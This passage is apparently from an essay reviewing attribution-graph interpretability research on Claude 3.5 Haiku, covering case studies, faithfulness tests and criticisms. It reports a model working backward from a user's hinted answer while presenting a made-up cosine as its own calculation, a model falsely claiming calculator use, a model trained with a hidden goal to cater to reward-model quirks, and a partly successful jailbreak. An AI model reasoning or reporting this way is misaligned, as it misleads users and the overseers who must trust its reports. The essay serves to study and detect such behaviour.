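Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and it would be useful to know whether the written steps match the internal ones. In the fifth case, a user asks for floor(5 × cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and says they got 4 by hand. The model can't compute this cosine directly, but it writes that cos(23423) is about 0.8, that five times this is about 4, and that the user is right.

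In the graph, the "8" in 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the 5 that the model is about to multiply by. Features for dividing 4 by 5 lead to a "say 8" feature. The model works out which cosine value would give the user's answer, then presents that value as if it had calculated it first. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

The true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like a reasonable estimate, and the written steps alone would not reveal that the model worked backward from the user's hint. Changing the hint does reveal this, because when the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3, the model produced a cosine that led to that number each time. The correct answer is 3, so when the user claimed 3, the model reached it using an incorrect cosine.

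Two comparisons help show that the hint is responsible. When the question used the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model finding the root of 64, and the model gave the correct answer, 4, whatever the user suggested. When the question used the cosine but gave no hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and wrote −0.8939. The graph for that answer looked like a guess, though Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. The method also doesn't explain why the model uses the hint, because that depends on attention patterns.

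### Other cases

The paper also traces the model's response to a medical question, where features for the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia guide what the model asks next. When the model refuses a request, features for particular dangers feed into more general "harmful request" features. The paper also examines why one attempt to bypass the model's safety training partly succeeds before the model begins to refuse.

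In another case, the team asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used much of the same circuitry each time. Of the 27 features in the supernodes that the team labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, although only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. When the team replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal activity for this to work. Haiku shares more features between languages than the team's smaller 18-layer model does, but English is still something of a default in its circuits.

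The last case concerns a separate version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. They used invented documents to teach it that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, have certain odd preferences. They then rewarded it for catering to some of these preferences and penalized it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the preferences that was active in all 100 short dialogues, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text appeared without the dialogue format.

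One of the supposed preferences was for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model often wrote such verses without having been directly trained to. Suppressing the preference features cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Training had directly encouraged the model to recommend chocolate in recipes, and that habit depended much less on these features. In that graph, ordinary cooking features promoted "chocolate" by themselves.

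## What are the main criticisms, and how well are they answered?

Most of the detailed evidence against attribution graphs comes from the team that invented them. Ameisen and colleagues published the method's error rates and several prompts on which it fails. Outside critics have mostly questioned the wider approach of explaining models through sparse features.

### Frozen attention

One of the clearest failures is on a very simple prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the "Sally" output, so it shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another. Researchers already had a good idea why. An attention layer consists of separate units called heads, and some, called induction heads, find an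 earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Older methods could uncover this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own method might count as a step backwards here.

A second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the question but does not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Investigating further, the team found three "correct answer" features and showed through interventions that they were important, but it could only guess how they directed attention. The team says it has found many prompts where the missing attention step makes the graphs "essentially useless".

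Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and the positions with the highest scores supply most of what the head carries over. Leaving aside some details, the score is

score = qᵀWk

where q is the residual stream at the current position, k is the residual stream at the earlier one, and W is a fixed matrix. If we write q as a sum of features aᵢfᵢ and k as a sum of features bⱼgⱼ, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

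score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀWgⱼ) + bias and error terms

Researchers can then list the pairs in order of size and read off which combinations drew the head's attention.

The explanation for the "Aunt Sally" prompt has two stages. First, some heads attend from a first name to the title just before it, which puts a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads look for both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from what the second group of heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

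In the multiple-choice question, the relevant attention heads attend to text carrying "correct answer" features. The team tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C, and reports that the results supported this explanation. But the team could not explain in any depth how the model decides that 1945 is correct, because error nodes obscured the information from the question.

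The new method also loses an advantage of the original graphs. Information can pass between two distant transcoder features through any chain of attention heads in the layers between them, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the effect of one feature on another through an MLP is then no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for inputs very close to the one studied. The method also explains each position's score separately, although positions compete for a head's attention and the explanation may lie in a low score at another position.

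Anthropic was still working on how to explain attention in 2026. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, introduced a tool for browsing what an attention head does across a large body of text, and used it to re-examine the head that had seemed to select multiple-choice answers. None of the examples that most strongly activated the head was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to have a broader role, helping the model repeat earlier content that the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced that this is a single behaviour, and they write that they don't know how to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. They note that existing attempts split a behaviour such as copying into many features when it might be better understood as one. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes another approach,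 also in response to the lack of tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

Researchers can now explain some of the cases they couldn't explain with the original graphs, but they need different components and a lot of manual inspection.

### Is the replacement faithful to the original?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model's output by construction, so the graph's accuracy has to be judged in other ways. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the team used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

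Another measure is reconstruction error, which is roughly the share of the MLP layers' output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. It was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best-known case studies used Haiku, so they rely on the less accurate of the two transcoders.

Even a perfect score on these measures would not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, because two systems can produce the same numbers by different steps. To test the steps, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to each pair. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features influence which others. However, the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and part of the agreement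 may come from the team's way of intervening, which nearly forces some direct effects to appear.

In a more demanding test, the team made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model and compared the effects in later layers. One layer on, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The normalized squared error, which also counts differences in size, was about 0.4. Agreement worsened with each further layer, as the direction of the response drifted gradually and its size could become badly wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so training a bigger one improves the imitation without making it more faithful in this sense. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization contributes to the errors in size.

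The team acknowledges that these results are hard to reconcile with the many successful interventions in the case studies. One likely reason is that the tests in the case studies are much less demanding. The researchers usually change a whole group of features and check whether the model's answer moves in the expected direction, which can happen even when most of the graph's detail is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues say their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

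They also give an example of how a cross-layer transcoder might mislead. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. If it does happen in the real model, the cross-layer graph reaches the right answer through different steps than the model does. But the per-layer transcoders also only imitate the model, so we can't tell from this comparison which graph is right.

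One way around this difficulty is to test the method on a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer must be greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that work together to suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

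Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which matched the model's next token 59% of the time. Goodfire computed a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. It then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured how strongly each feature promoted or suppressed every possible ending.

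Many of the features were clearly relevant. The strongest input to the answer "18" came from a feature that is active in text just before later dates, including one in Roman numerals. But that feature promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs, and ranked 14th of 137 in influence. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd years and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons".

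Goodfire considers this a successful replication, though the picture is less clean than the one from 2023. It could not explain why some features seemed to do one thing in ordinary text and another in its measurements, and it suggests that choosing features from several prompts instead of one might have removed some distractions. I think the transcoder got close to the known mechanism without much manual work, but a researcher might not have recovered that mechanism from this graph alone.

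### Selection and judgement

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the published cases are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does, so we can't infer from them how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead or reasons in steps. The methods paper partly addresses this by evaluating graphs on 260 randomly sampled pieces of text, but those tests measure things like how much influence comes from error nodes, not whether a person learned anything from the graph.

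Researchers must also use their judgement to group similar features into supernodes, which they need partly because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand helps with this, but the team says that it takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism, since different members of the same group may be active on each. The team did not measure how much of the model's behaviour its final simplified diagrams explain. It argues that these diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

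The interventions often need strengths well outside the normal range, which the team attributes to its features capturing only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but a strong enough intervention might also change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The researchers also typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

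Some of the intervention checks could hardly fail. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers have to choose where an intervention ends. Suppose they change a feature in layer 1 and end the intervention at layer 5. In constrained patching, they compute the altered MLP outputs for layers 1 to 5 in advance and hold them fixed. A feature in layer 3 then has to change as its direct edge predicts, because nothing else in the model can react. Only after layer 5 can the original model's behavior differ from the graph's predictions, either because a mechanism missing from the graph outweighs the predicted effect or because a predicted chain of effects doesn't exist.

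Changes in the model's answers, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento, are much better evidence, since constrained patching doesn't guarantee them.

### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes can hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled letters and odd capitalization in the request. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, and people often use such text when they try to get around a model's safety training.

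The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. In the Michael Jordan case, a standard graph would not include the suppressed "can't answer" features. The team found them by comparing the question with the one about Michael Batkin. This works when a researcher can think of a suitable comparison, but there are tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for those that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

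These gaps matter most for safety. Lindsey and colleagues hope the method will help people audit models for deception or hidden goals, but warn against exaggerating how ready it is. They say finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method has a significant chance of missing the important step.

### Do simpler methods work better?

In March 2025, the month the two papers came out, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a Gemma model, including requests disguised by tricks that were absent from their detectors' training data. Their baseline, a linear probe that learns a single direction in the model's activity from labelled examples, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar data. The best single autoencoder feature did worse. Combinations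 of five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar data but did less well on new data, the reverse of what the team had expected.

The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It also doubted that related techniques, including transcoders, would be "a gamechanger any time soon". It did find sparse autoencoder features useful for debugging. Using one of them, it discovered that only the harmless examples in the training data contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could spot such flaws about as well.

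Sam Marks, who helped develop the hidden-goal model that Lindsey and colleagues examined, disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed. Marks argued that even a perfect set of features might not make a better detector than an ordinary probe, so the result is weak evidence about whether the features are accurate. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and exact account of a model's concepts should lower their expectations, but thought approximate interpretability could still be useful, especially when there is no labelled data to train a probe.

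Neither side was testing attribution graphs, which are meant to suggest how a model reached an answer. The DeepMind result is still relevant to them, because if features don't capture harmful intent cleanly, a supernode labelled "harmful request" may be less precise than it looks. Another researcher in the exchange with Marks liked the two Anthropic papers as a source of hypotheses, and praised them for accepting manual adjustment instead of claiming to have found the model's true units. But this researcher was unsure whether the method produces better hypotheses than less demanding techniques, some of which need no access to a model's internals.

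Lindsey and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that a probe may be easier to use once someone has a hypothesis, but they expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part. They say many of their findings surprised them, but they did not record their predictions beforehand or run a blinded comparison. Having one group use graphs and another use simpler tools to study the same unexplained behaviour would provide better evidence than either side's impressions.

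In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and doubt that the field as a whole will succeed. They describe the returns from interpretability so far as "roughly nonexistent". They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any summary would tend to drop the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach that Hendrycks has helped develop.

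Their article doesn't discuss the two Anthropic papers, but some of the team's findings support it. Lindsey and colleagues call the complexity of the model's mechanisms their most consistent finding, and the scrambled request is an example of an unusual case that the method can't handle. The argument is weaker against more modest uses. A graph doesn't have to summarize a whole model to show that the model worked backwards from a user's hint, and later studies have used other methods to find the two-step Dallas mechanism in other models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford disputes the charge that interpretability has produced nothing useful. He says that the discovery of induction heads, for example, led to better designs for another type of language model. His example supports the field, though not attribution graphs in particular.

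### Do laboratories still use attribution graphs?

Google DeepMind's team has moved further away from this kind of work. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers can measure progress. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. Leo Gao defended the older ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Gao's hopes rest partly on newer work on sparse circuits, so the essay is not a defence of transcoders.

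Lindsey and colleagues called their cross-layer transcoder method a "stepping stone" and thought it quite likely that they would soon publish something significantly different. Anthropic's attention work has since used other kinds of features, first from sparse autoencoders and then, in *HeadVis*, from a variant called a weakly causal crosscoder. Yet in May 2026 Luger and colleagues still described transcoder features as imperfect but valuable for tracing full circuits. These papers don't establish how much Anthropic relies on attribution graphs when it checks a new model before release.
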